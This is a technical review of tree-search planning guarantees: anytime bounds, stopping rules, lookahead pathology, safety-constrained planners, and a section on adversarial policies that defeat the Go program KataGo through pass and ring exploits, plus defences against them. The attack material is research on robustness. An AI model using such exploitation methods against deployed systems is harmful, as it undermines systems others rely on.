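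In their experiment, Kong and Indelman set β to 2 instead of deriving it. The test problem has three actions and a planning depth of three. The theorem rests on a recursion from Shah and colleagues, which gives a β of at least 10⁴⁰⁴ at that depth with three actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a gap of 0.1 at every node. The margin after 5,000 simulations would then be about 10²⁰¹, for a quantity that cannot exceed 3.

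Even with β = 2, the reported bound is wide. At 90% confidence it averages 2.02, while values in the problem lie between 0 and 2.85. If the search's estimate falls near the middle of that range, the bound excludes none of those values. Of the 2.02, 0.10 comes from the number of simulations and 1.92 from sorting the readings into cells. The 1.92 is identical at 80%, 85% and 90% confidence, probably because the cell radius has reached the cap that Kong and Indelman set. The planner performed about as well as the standard one, with an average return of 6.04 against 6.09. The theorem improves on a purely asymptotic guarantee because it establishes the rate of convergence, but a robot can't yet use it to decide when to stop searching.

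### Bounds computed during the search

A planner can avoid unknown constants by keeping track of what it has not yet examined. Barenboim and Indelman do this in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*. Their planner explores only some of the possible observations and, in a second version, only some of the states. It adds up the exact probability of the futures it has covered. The true value of a policy then differs from the computed value by at most

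R · Σ (1 − probability covered up to step t),

where R is the largest reward in one step and the sum runs over the remaining steps.

With the belief in the staircase example, the chance of a beep is 12.5%, so a planner that considers only silence covers 87.5% of the futures one step ahead. If it leaves out the same share at each of ten steps, and rewards are at most 10 per step, its value estimate could be wrong by 48 out of a possible 100. Leaving out only 1% per step reduces the possible error to 5.3.

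Adding the bound to an action's computed value gives an upper limit on what the action could be worth. Once that limit is below what another action is sure to achieve, the planner can permanently discard the first action. Barenboim and Indelman also use the upper limits to decide where to search next, and prove that this finds the optimal solution in finite time. The user doesn't need to know the gap between the actions' values, because the search continues until the bounds separate the actions. The bounds hold with certainty, so checking them repeatedly doesn't weaken the guarantee.

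This formula requires explicit probabilities for the initial state, transitions and observations, whereas UCT needs only a simulator. The spaces must also be discrete, because any finite set of exact readings from a continuous sensor has total probability zero. The formula's bounds are valid at every moment, but they can remain too wide to distinguish between any actions before the budget runs out.

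Another approach is to let the search run until the evidence is strong enough. *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to decide whether the value at the root of a game tree is at least some threshold. Each leaf returns random rewards with an unknown mean. At every step, the algorithm computes how much better the rewards so far fit its current answer than the opposite one. It stops when this difference exceeds a limit that rises slowly with the number of samples, and the probability of stopping with a wrong answer is at most δ.

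At nodes where the player moves, one good move is enough to show that the player can win, so evidence from the available moves adds up. At nodes where the opponent moves, every reply must be good for the player, so the combined evidence is only as strong as that for the reply with the weakest evidence.

Nameki and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples is asymptotically optimal as δ goes to zero. In the simplest case, a single leaf returns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.5. At δ = 5%, the limiting formula gives about 150 samples, but the stopping rule needs about 920 because it includes terms that become less important as δ shrinks. In larger trees, the number of samples also depends on how the algorithm distributes them. In their experiments, a standard method with the same asymptotic optimality needed about ten times the theoretical minimum,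 and their change to it reduced the number several-fold.

The guarantee applies to a fixed tree with independent samples at each leaf. In a game program those samples would be random playouts, so the certified value is the value of the game when play is random beyond the leaves. The time needed to reach an answer is also random, so a robot with a hard deadline may have to act before the stopping condition is met.

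### Stopping when the results look good

Planners often use less careful stopping rules. Suppose the delivery robot's route has a 2% risk of a fall on each trip, and its planner tests the route in batches of 150 simulated trips. Each batch has a 4.8% chance of containing no falls. If the planner decides in advance to run one batch, a clean result is fair evidence, at the 95% level, that the risk is below 2%. If it instead runs fresh batches until one is clean, it has an even chance of getting a clean batch within 14 tries and will always get one eventually, so that batch is worthless as evidence.

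Pooling all the trips slows this down but does not prevent it. A confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with an anytime guarantee, does. The simplest construction works like a bet. Let S be the total by which the first n results exceed their true mean. For results between 0 and 1, and any positive number λ, the quantity

exp(λS − λ²n/8)

starts at 1 and does not grow on average, like the fortune of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 into 20, however long the game lasts and whatever rule ends it. So with 95% probability the quantity stays below 20 for ever, and the observed average exceeds the true mean by less than ln 20/(λn) + λ/8 at every n.

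A single λ leaves a margin of λ/8 that never shrinks. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard and colleagues combine many values of λ to remove it. For values between 0 and 1, one of their formulas gives a margin of

0.85 · √((ln ln 2n + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n).

At 95% confidence this compares as follows with Hoeffding's inequality, used for one n or with the failure probability shared out among all n:

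| Simulations | Hoeffding, n fixed beforehand | Confidence sequence | Hoeffding, shared out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.094 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |

The confidence sequence needs about 2,340 simulations instead of 1,000 to match the fixed margin of 0.043, but it lets the planner check after every simulation and stop for any reason. Howard and colleagues have another version that adapts to the observed variance and can be much narrower for rare events such as falls.

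*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that intervals that are exact at every sample size need strong assumptions, such as known limits on the values. A simulator with capped rewards meets that condition.

A harder problem is that UCT changes its choices as it searches, so a confidence sequence around the average at its root covers the average value of the search's play so far, which may be well below the value of the best plan. The method works best for testing a finished plan with fresh simulations. If the planner tests several plans and keeps the one that looks best, it must also divide the 5% among them. With 20 plans and 1,000 simulations each, the margin rises from 0.065 to 0.076.

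### Choosing well after few simulations

Simple regret is what a planner loses by acting on its final choice. UCT is designed to limit total regret, which is the loss summed over all the simulations. Nameki and colleagues describe methods designed for total regret as suboptimal for finding the best action. UCT tries actions that look slightly worse less and less often. With two actions whose values differ by 0.1 and c = √2, it gives the worse one about 880 of the first 10,000 simulations, but only about 2,500 of the first million. If the early averages rank the two actions wrongly, the better one gets very few simulations that could correct the ranking.

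Feldman and Domshlak designed BRUE to minimise simple regret. Each simulation picks random actions down to a certain depth, which changes from one simulation to the next, and then follows the best actions found so far. It updates only the estimate at the point where the random actions ended. This keeps exploratory mistakes further down the tree out of the averages, whereas UCT includes them. Feldman and Domshlak proved that, for problems with a finite horizon and bounded rewards, simple regret falls exponentially with the number of simulations.

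This rate is much faster in the limit than a polynomial one, but the exponent depends on the number of actions, the horizon, the transition probabilities and the gap. The lower bound of Kearns and colleagues also applies to BRUE, so BRUE needs at least about 2^h simulations to do well on a tree with one hidden reward.

Gumbel AlphaZero, which Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, has a guarantee for budgets as small as two simulations. With few simulations, AlphaZero's search may fail to improve on its neural network because it never tries some moves. The Gumbel version draws a few different moves at random according to the network's probabilities, then divides its simulations among them in rounds, dropping the worse half after each round.

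The draw adds random noise (from the Gumbel distribution, hence the name) to the logarithm of each move's probability. Choosing the move with the highest total would be the same as drawing one move from the network. The search also adds a term that rises with the move's estimated value, so it can replace the network's draw only with a move that has a higher estimate. If the estimates are correct, the chosen move is on average at least as good as one drawn from the network.

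Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their true values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Sampling one move from these probabilities gives an average value of 0.56, while sampling two different moves and playing the better one gives 0.71. Danihelka and colleagues reported that their method matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari games, and did much better than earlier versions with few simulations.

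This guarantee holds for a finite budget and doesn't depend on an unknown gap, but it is weaker than the others. It compares the search with the network, not with the best policy, which would earn 0.9 in the example. It also assumes correct value estimates, and with two simulations those come almost entirely from the network. If the network has never learned that the staircase is dangerous, the search can choose the stairs and the theorem's reasoning will still hold for the values it was given.

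## Where has convergent search chosen badly at budgets in real use?

A search can get worse with more compute before it converges to the best action. UCT's convergence theorem guarantees only that the chance of a wrong choice eventually goes to zero, so a planner may choose well after 100 simulations and badly after 10,000 without contradicting it. Researchers have so far shown this decline in UCT only in artificial games. The more practical problem, which they have found in chess and Go, is that a search with a convergence guarantee can keep choosing losing moves at budgets far beyond normal use.

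### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Before MCTS, most game programs used minimax search. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial board games in which minimax chose worse moves the further ahead it looked, an effect known as lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) recount its history in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

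Searching further ahead can make a program's judgments less accurate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose every position offers two moves. In a lost position both moves lose, and in a won position exactly one move wins. The program's estimate has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about each position. With one move of lookahead, a lost position looks won if the estimate is wrong about either of the next two positions, which happens 19% of the time. A won position looks lost if the estimate is wrong about the winning move and right about the losing one, which happens 9% of the time. The average error therefore rises from 10% to 14%. It reaches 17% with two moves of lookahead, 27% with four and 36% with six. If both moves win in every won position, however, four moves of lookahead bring the average error below 1%.

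So lookahead can amplify errors or remove them, depending on the game. Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the pathology is worst when positions offer many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation has only a few distinct levels. They did not find it widespread in real games, although it occurs in parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah.

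### Games with one winning move

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT has the same problem. They designed "critical win-loss games", which are generated only where the search explores, because the games from the 1980s had to fit entirely in memory. Every position is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move is losing, all moves lose. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a rate of 0 every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at a rate of 1 only one does.

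The search also needed estimates of who was winning. Nguyen and Ramanujan drew these at random from the scores that Stockfish, a strong chess program, gives to won and lost chess positions. For each setting they generated 500 games, each 50 moves deep, and ran UCT for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations.

| Critical rate | Effect of a larger budget on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy fell below its level at 10 simulations in all settings tested |
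| 0.9 | Accuracy fell mainly with many moves per position and a high exploration constant |
| 0.5 | Almost no decline |

UCT's averaging explains much of this. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, all the positions one move after the winning move are wins for the player, against half of those one move after the losing move. After two moves the shares are 50% and 25%, and after three they are 75% and 62.5%. The difference halves with every move and is 0.1 percentage points after ten. The averages therefore differ clearly in a small tree, where most positions are close to the decision, but in a large tree, where most are far away, they can be so close that chance determines which is higher. UCT eventually overcomes this by concentrating its simulations on each side's best replies, but a larger tree can reduce accuracy before then.

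Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove a theorem. At a critical rate of 1, UCT with a budget of N simulations shows the pathology, even if it receives the true value of every position, whenever the exploration constant c is at least

√(N³ / (2 ln N)).

For a budget of N = 10,000 simulations, the theorem requires a constant of about 233,000. Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 in their chess experiments, and a typical textbook value is √2. Even a budget of 10 simulations requires 14.7. When position values lie between 0 and 1, a constant that large makes the simulation results irrelevant, and the search visits all branches equally. The theorem therefore covers settings that nobody would use, and the evidence for pathology at normal settings comes from the experiments. Nguyen and Ramanujan note more mildly that pathology often appeared at much lower constants than the theorem requires.

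Coquelin and Munos had proposed more exploration as a remedy for UCT's failure on the D-chain, but in the experiments on critical win-loss games, more exploration tended to make the decline worse. These games also have no hidden reward. Both players have exponentially many winning endings, and the same critical rate applies to both.

It is less clear how far this applies to real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to judge about 20,000 chess positions per sample and found critical rates above 0.9 in 40–50% of them, so unforgiving positions are common in chess. Later in the game, most rates were close to 0 or 1. By contrast, the artificial games keep one critical rate throughout, and their evaluation errors are unrelated from one position to the next, a condition that favours pathology. On the original games from the 1980s, UCT showed little or no decline. Nguyen and Ramanujan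 leave open whether such a decline occurs in any real application, and recommend that users plot accuracy against budget before relying on UCT.

### Shallow traps in chess

UCT did badly in chess for a simpler reason. Many chess moves look good but have a short refutation. Ramanujan and colleagues call the resulting position a search trap if the opponent can force a win within a few moves, and a soft trap if the opponent can force a large advantage. They compared minimax searches two and eight moves deep on 50 games between grandmasters. In 52% of the games, the two searches gave significantly different values for the best move at least once. In one example Black is in check, and the shallow search moves the king into the corner, which lets White trap a rook by advancing a pawn. The deeper search prevents this with a pawn move.

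Averaging makes such traps hard for UCT to detect. Suppose a tempting move allows 30 replies. After 29 of them, the player has a 60% chance of winning, but the other reply refutes the move and the player loses. A safe alternative gives a 50% chance. After one simulation of each reply, the tempting move averages 58% and still looks better. Its average falls below 50% only when more than a sixth of its simulations follow the refutation. If the refutation also needs a precise follow-up, early simulations may miss it, and UCT will then be slow to try the refutation again.

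Ramanujan and colleagues measured how much this weakens play by giving UCT the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess in place of random playouts. This change keeps the convergence guarantee and made UCT much stronger. With 1,000 simulations, the new version scored 96.5% against ordinary UCT with 10,000. But even with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a two-move minimax search with the same evaluation, which looks at roughly 1,000 positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the difference in efficiency came from how UCT used its budget.

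The comparison reverses when neither program has chess knowledge. UCT scored 94% against a four-move minimax search that relied on random playouts and had a similar budget. Ramanujan and colleagues found that, on artificial trees, the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves, and that averaging made early mistakes slow to correct.

### Two limit theorems behind a Go program

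AlphaZero-style programs later became very strong at both chess and Go. One of them is KataGo, an open-source Go program. Its search relies mainly on its neural network's probability for each possible next move and estimate of the chance of winning. The network also makes other predictions, such as the margin of victory. KataGo counts its budget in visits, which are simulations in the sense used so far. It learns by self-play, playing against itself and training the network to predict the search's choices and the winner.

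*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to expect a superhuman Go program to be hard to beat. First, an infinite search would evaluate every move perfectly. Second, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In Go, no opponent could do better against an equilibrium strategy than a perfect player would.

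The classic procedure with this property is fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951. Each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest version learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and never settles. With averaging, the frequency of each move approaches one third.

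KataGo's training differs from this ideal and is also finite. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on about 57 million games. At 300 moves per game, which is a high estimate, those games contain fewer than 2 × 10¹⁰ of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### An opponent trained to find the weak spot

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. Its search predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's network, instead of assuming an opponent like itself as a normal search would. The adversary started with random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved to a later version or one with more search, ending at 131,072 visits per move.

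When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games by exploiting passes. A game of Go ends when both players pass. In these games, KataGo's network typically predicted that KataGo would win by about 134 points, so KataGo passed, and the adversary then passed too and won by an average of 86 points. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Another adversary, which used more compute to simulate KataGo's search exactly, won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32 visits or more.

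Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and trained another adversary against this defended version. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The new adversary exploits a different weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which it slowly surrounds and captures. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

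| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | defended | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | defended | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | undefended | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | undefended | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | undefended | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already far stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are less precise than the others because, with 50 games, a result of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. The test at 10 million visits also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread.

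The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs and ranked at about novice level on a public Go server. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 (a data-centre graphics processor), or about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A version with half that training won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

A human expert can also carry out the attack. One member of the team, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. He also beat KataGo itself at 100,000 visits per move. But KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before. Such rings are rare in normal play, so the win rates measure how KataGo does against an opponent that seeks them out and are weak evidence of how often it would fail by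 accident.

### How much search repairs the mistake

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but this drop may overstate how much KataGo's play improves. The adversary models KataGo as playing without search, and that model becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. When an older adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won all its games in the range tested.

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on fixed positions. They took the last winnable position from each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and had KataGo search those positions with more visits.

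| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with a winning move ranked first | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

This is good evidence that a feasible amount of search helps, but the improvement was not steady in every position. In one, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and a winning one again at 250,000.

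Those ten games came from an older adversary that had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits. The final adversary sets deeper traps. In a sample of 25 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a smaller search. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five. At the speed quoted above, each of those searches would take more than four days on consumer hardware.

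The attacker had thus adapted to the defender's budget. A budget that is large enough against one opponent may be too small against another that trained against that budget.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for the equivalent of another 1,155 V100 days, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

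Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was this same training on ring positions, which KataGo's developer had continued and expanded. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries after each defence.

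| Network under attack | Type of attack | Training compute, relative to the network's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After the arms race | ring | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After the arms race | ring, "atari" variant | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
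| Vision transformer | ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

Dashes mark combinations without a published figure here. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The "atari" variant leaves many stones one move from capture. The 467% figure is high because the transformer had a short training run and the attacker's total includes all the compute used to train the original adversary.

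All three defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on or made new attacks take more computation to find, but none prevented new ones. The network produced by the arms race was also weaker than the original undefended network, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that generating attacks with less computation might allow a more complete defence.

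The transformer had the same weakness despite its very different design, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a more likely cause than the convolutional design. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions with large rings of stones. Many people had suspected the convolutional design because a network that judges a group of stones mainly by local patterns might well fail on a large ring.

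There seem to be no published attack results for KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks. KataGo's training site lists strong networks from March and April 2026, but their ratings come from games between KataGo networks. These ratings don't show whether the networks are still vulnerable to attack, since a network may beat all its predecessors and still have the same weakness.

A recent match is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength at a fixed budget. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and Shin had five hours for the game. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and keeping his handicap lead. Nothing in the report suggests a ring attack, and a loss from a heavily unfavourable starting position is not evidence of a search failure.

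### Search or evaluation

Strictly speaking, every game KataGo has lost from a winning position was lost because its search stopped early, since an infinite search would have found the right move. It is more useful to compare how much each part of the system would have to change to prevent the mistake.

In the pass attack, the evaluation was almost completely wrong, but 32 visits were enough to correct it. More search also largely stopped the "atari" attack, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the search grew eightfold. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a summary of the defence experiments, suggests that the gift and "atari" attacks work by pushing the disaster just beyond what the network can recognise without search. This fits the "atari" attack, which weakens as search increases, but is less convincing for the gift attack, in which the disaster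 is only about three moves away. Whatever the explanation, a moderate increase in budget is a practical remedy for attacks of this kind.

The ring attack, by contrast, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network after a sixteenfold increase in visits, down from 75%. If its win rate continued to fall at that pace, which nobody has tested, KataGo would need on the order of 100 million visits per move to bring it down to 5%. Changing the evaluation had a much larger effect. Even with a billion visits, KataGo's 2022 network did not find the winning move in any of the five positions tested, while the 2023 network, which had trained on rings, won every test game against the same adversary with 32 visits per move. The two tests are not identical, since the newer network may also build fewer rings, but the difference is so large that the learned evaluation seems mostly responsible for the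 ring attack's success.

KataGo's search averages the network's estimates, much as UCT averages rewards, which helps explain why more visits do so little here. Suppose the losing move averages 0.99 and the move that would save the ring averages 0.95. The ranking changes only when more than 4% of the visits below the losing move end in the capture, or about 40,000 out of a million. But the network rates the positions leading to the capture as safe for KataGo, so the moves that reach them look bad for the attacker, and the search tends to give them few visits.

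In the chess result, by contrast, minimax and UCT shared an evaluation and minimax needed far fewer positions to play equally well, so a better use of the budget would have helped most. A user who knows only that a planner converges can't tell which of the two situations applies. Tseng and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish them. It measures how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve with more search, and compares this with its improvement against a copy of itself that keeps a fixed budget. If the program improves much more slowly against the attacker, the evaluation keeps misdirecting the extra search. None of their defended networks did well on this test against the strongest attacks.

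The evaluation comes from training that stopped early, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that longer self-play would fix it. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 network had received almost twice as much training as the 2022 one, including more than a year of practice on rings. It still lost most of its games to the new adversary at 65,536 visits. The proof that self-play converges to unexploitable play applies to an idealised procedure that KataGo does not follow, so it does not guarantee that even unlimited training of this kind would remove the weakness.

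## Is a planner that meets its safety limit only at convergence safe when interrupted?

A planner that meets its safety limit only at convergence is generally not safe when interrupted. The standard way to give tree search a safety limit is to penalize risk and adjust the size of the penalty while the search runs. Until the search has the right penalty and the right values for the actions, its answer may break the limit. Several newer planners are designed to be safe sooner, by removing dangerous actions during the search or by working out in advance which actions are dangerous.

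### A price on risk

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, introduced CC-POMCP, which adds a cost limit to a version of UCT for partially observable problems. It tries to maximise a policy's expected reward R while keeping its expected cost C at or below a limit c. The price λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The planner subtracts λ from the reward for every unit of cost and otherwise plans as usual. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, describe the exact method as three steps that repeat:

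1. Solve the planning problem for the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Work out the expected cost C of the resulting policy.
3. Change λ to λ + η(C − c), or to zero if that is negative, where η is a step size.

The weight λ on risk rises while the policy is too risky and falls while it is more cautious than necessary. The highest achievable value of R − λ(C − c) is a convex function of λ, so these steps move λ towards the function's minimum, where λ balances reward and risk correctly.

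Step 1 requires a solved planning problem, but UCT solves it only in the limit. CC-POMCP updates λ after every simulation without waiting for a solution, using the current cost estimate at the root. Its guarantee therefore requires both the tree and λ to converge, and doesn't bound the policy's cost after any finite number of simulations. Reinforcement learning often uses the same kind of multiplier, but adjusts it over a whole training run.

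### Stopping before the price is right

Suppose a risky action earns a reward of 1 and fails with probability 0.3, while a safe action earns 0.5 and never fails. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.1. The penalty weight on risk starts at zero and is updated with a step size of 0.1. To isolate the effect of this weight, suppose the search's estimates of each action's reward and risk are already exact.

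The penalty weight λ rises by 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.02 each time the planner ranks the risky action higher, and falls by 0.01 each time it ranks the safe one higher. After the penalty for risk, the risky action is worth 1 − 0.3λ, so the planner ranks it higher until λ passes 5/3.

| Updates so far | Price | Risky action, after charge | Safe action | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | risky |
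| 50 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.5 | risky |
| 83 | 1.66 | 0.502 | 0.5 | risky |
| 84 | 1.68 | 0.496 | 0.5 | safe |
| 85 | 1.67 | 0.499 | 0.5 | safe |
| 86 | 1.66 | 0.502 | 0.5 | risky |

If the planner has to act before the 84th update, it takes the risky action, which carries three times the permitted risk. From then on it repeats a cycle of two safe choices and one risky one. Over a cycle the average risk is exactly the permitted 0.1, and the average reward is 0.67, the most any policy can earn within the limit. But only the average meets the limit, and one interruption in three produces an action with a risk of 0.3.

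CC-POMCP can choose between actions at random, and here it should choose the risky action with probability 1/3 and the safe action with probability 2/3. The Lagrange multiplier alone doesn't determine these probabilities, because at 5/3 both actions are worth 0.5 and every mix has the same value. The planner has to derive the probabilities from its cost estimates, which may also be far from correct when the search stops.

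Choosing at random from all the preferences so far would not solve the problem either. As long as the price never has to be reset to zero, the average risk over the first n updates exceeds the limit by exactly λ/(ηn). In the example, the average risk is 11% after 1,680 updates and 10.1% after 16,800.

Rare failures make the wait much longer. In the staircase example, the short route is worth 7.8 points with a 2% risk of a fall, the long route is worth 5, and the limit is 0.1%. The penalty multiplier must reach 140 before the planner chooses the long route. With the same step size, it rises by only 0.0019 per update, so this takes about 74,000 updates. A step size of 100 would reduce that to 74, but if each update relied on a single simulated trip, one fall would raise the multiplier by about 100. A large multiplier also slows the search itself. At 140, a good trip counts as 8 and a fall as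 −142, so the averages need many simulations to settle. Zhitnikov and Indelman raise the same concern about large multipliers.

Starting with a high λ is safer. From λ = 3, the planner in the first example would choose the safe action for 134 updates before trying the risky one. It would collect less reward than it could during that time, which a robot can usually tolerate. However, a high λ discourages only dangers that have already occurred in a simulation.

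### Spending the same allowance twice

Some violations would remain even with unlimited simulations. After each real action, the planner must calculate how much of its cost allowance is left. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) shows that CC-POMCP can miscalculate this.

In the paper's counterexample, the limit on expected cost is 0.5, and the first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the bad state, the agent always incurs a cost of 1. This adds 0.5 to the expected cost, which is the entire limit, so the agent should incur no cost in the good state. But CC-POMCP's update ignores which state the agent has reached, so it still allows a cost of 0.5 in the good state, and the planner incurs it. The total expected cost is 0.75, 50% above the limit.

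Zhitnikov and Indelman raise the related objection that planners of this kind enforce the limit only at the root of the tree, so they plan as if they would not enforce it again at later decisions. Zhitnikov and Indelman credit Ho and colleagues with correcting this in 2023, for problems with discrete states and observations, by applying the limit at every node.

### Deleting dangerous actions

Zhitnikov and Indelman's own planner uses a required probability of being safe, q, instead of a weighted penalty for safety violations. Whenever a simulation reaches a new belief in the tree, the planner tests it twice, once after the action but before the sensor reading, and once after the reading. If the probability of being safe is below q either time, the planner deletes the action that led there, with everything below it, and tries another action from the same node.

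The constraint requires that, with probability one, every belief along the robot's future path passes the test. A single failed belief therefore rules out an action, so the test works after any number of simulations and doesn't depend on an average converging.

The planner then corrects the averages higher up. If a node has N visits with average value V, and the deleted action accounted for n of them with average Q, the new average is

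(N · V − n · Q) / (N − n).

Suppose 80 of 100 simulations took the short route, averaging 7.8, and 20 took the long route, averaging 5. The node's average is 7.24. If the planner deleted the short route without this correction, it would still value the node at 7.24, although the only remaining route averages 5.

The planner needs at least one action that always passes the safety check, such as staying still. In one experiment, even staying still failed because some of the robot's possible positions lay inside obstacles and staying still left them there, so the planner deleted every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman fixed this by discarding such positions before each step, reasoning that a robot that is still running cannot have crashed.

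They must also assume that the robot's motion errors are bounded. If the errors followed the usual bell curve, any movement would have a tiny chance of ending anywhere, so a long enough search would eventually sample a disaster for every action.

### What the tree has not sampled

The guarantee covers only the tree built so far, not sensor readings the search has yet to sample. Suppose q is 0.85 and an action leaves the delivery robot with a 10% probability of being at the edge of the stairs, which counts as unsafe. Before the reading, the robot is safe with probability 0.9, so the action passes. If the sensor stays silent, the probability rises to 0.98 and the action still passes. If the sensor beeps, which happens 12.5% of the time, the probability drops to 0.36 and the planner deletes the action.

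The action stays in the tree until the search samples a beep, and the guarantee still holds in the meantime. The search has a 51% chance of not having sampled a beep after five readings, and a 26% chance after ten. With continuous sensors, tree search adds new readings more and more slowly so that it can visit each one often enough. If it allows √n readings after n visits, it needs 400 visits to reach twenty readings, and it still has a 7% chance of having missed the beep.

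The test before the reading helps because it averages over all possible readings. If that average is below q, at least one reading must lead to an unsafe belief, so the planner can delete the action without finding out which reading it is. But an average above q doesn't mean every reading is safe, as the staircase example shows.

The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the beliefs. The planner represents each belief by a fixed number of sampled positions, called particles (500 in the experiments), which Zhitnikov and Indelman treat as exact. If the true risk is 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 independent particles lands in the unsafe region, so the action can pass even with q set to 1. Errors in the model of the robot or building are more serious, because more sampling can't reveal a staircase that is missing from the map.

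Finally, the limit applies to each step. In the version that discards unsafe positions, a robot with a 99% chance of surviving each step could have an 18% chance of an accident over twenty steps.

More computation reduces the first of these gaps, but nobody has shown how fast. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove an exponential convergence rate for the values but say they have no rate for the constraint. They also assume without proof that if the constraint estimated from the tree converges, it converges to the true constraint.

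### Collisions at small budgets

Zhitnikov and Indelman compared their planner with the dual-ascent planner from *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022), which extends CC-POMCP to continuous spaces. They set the permitted cost to zero and gave both planners the same definition of an unsafe belief.

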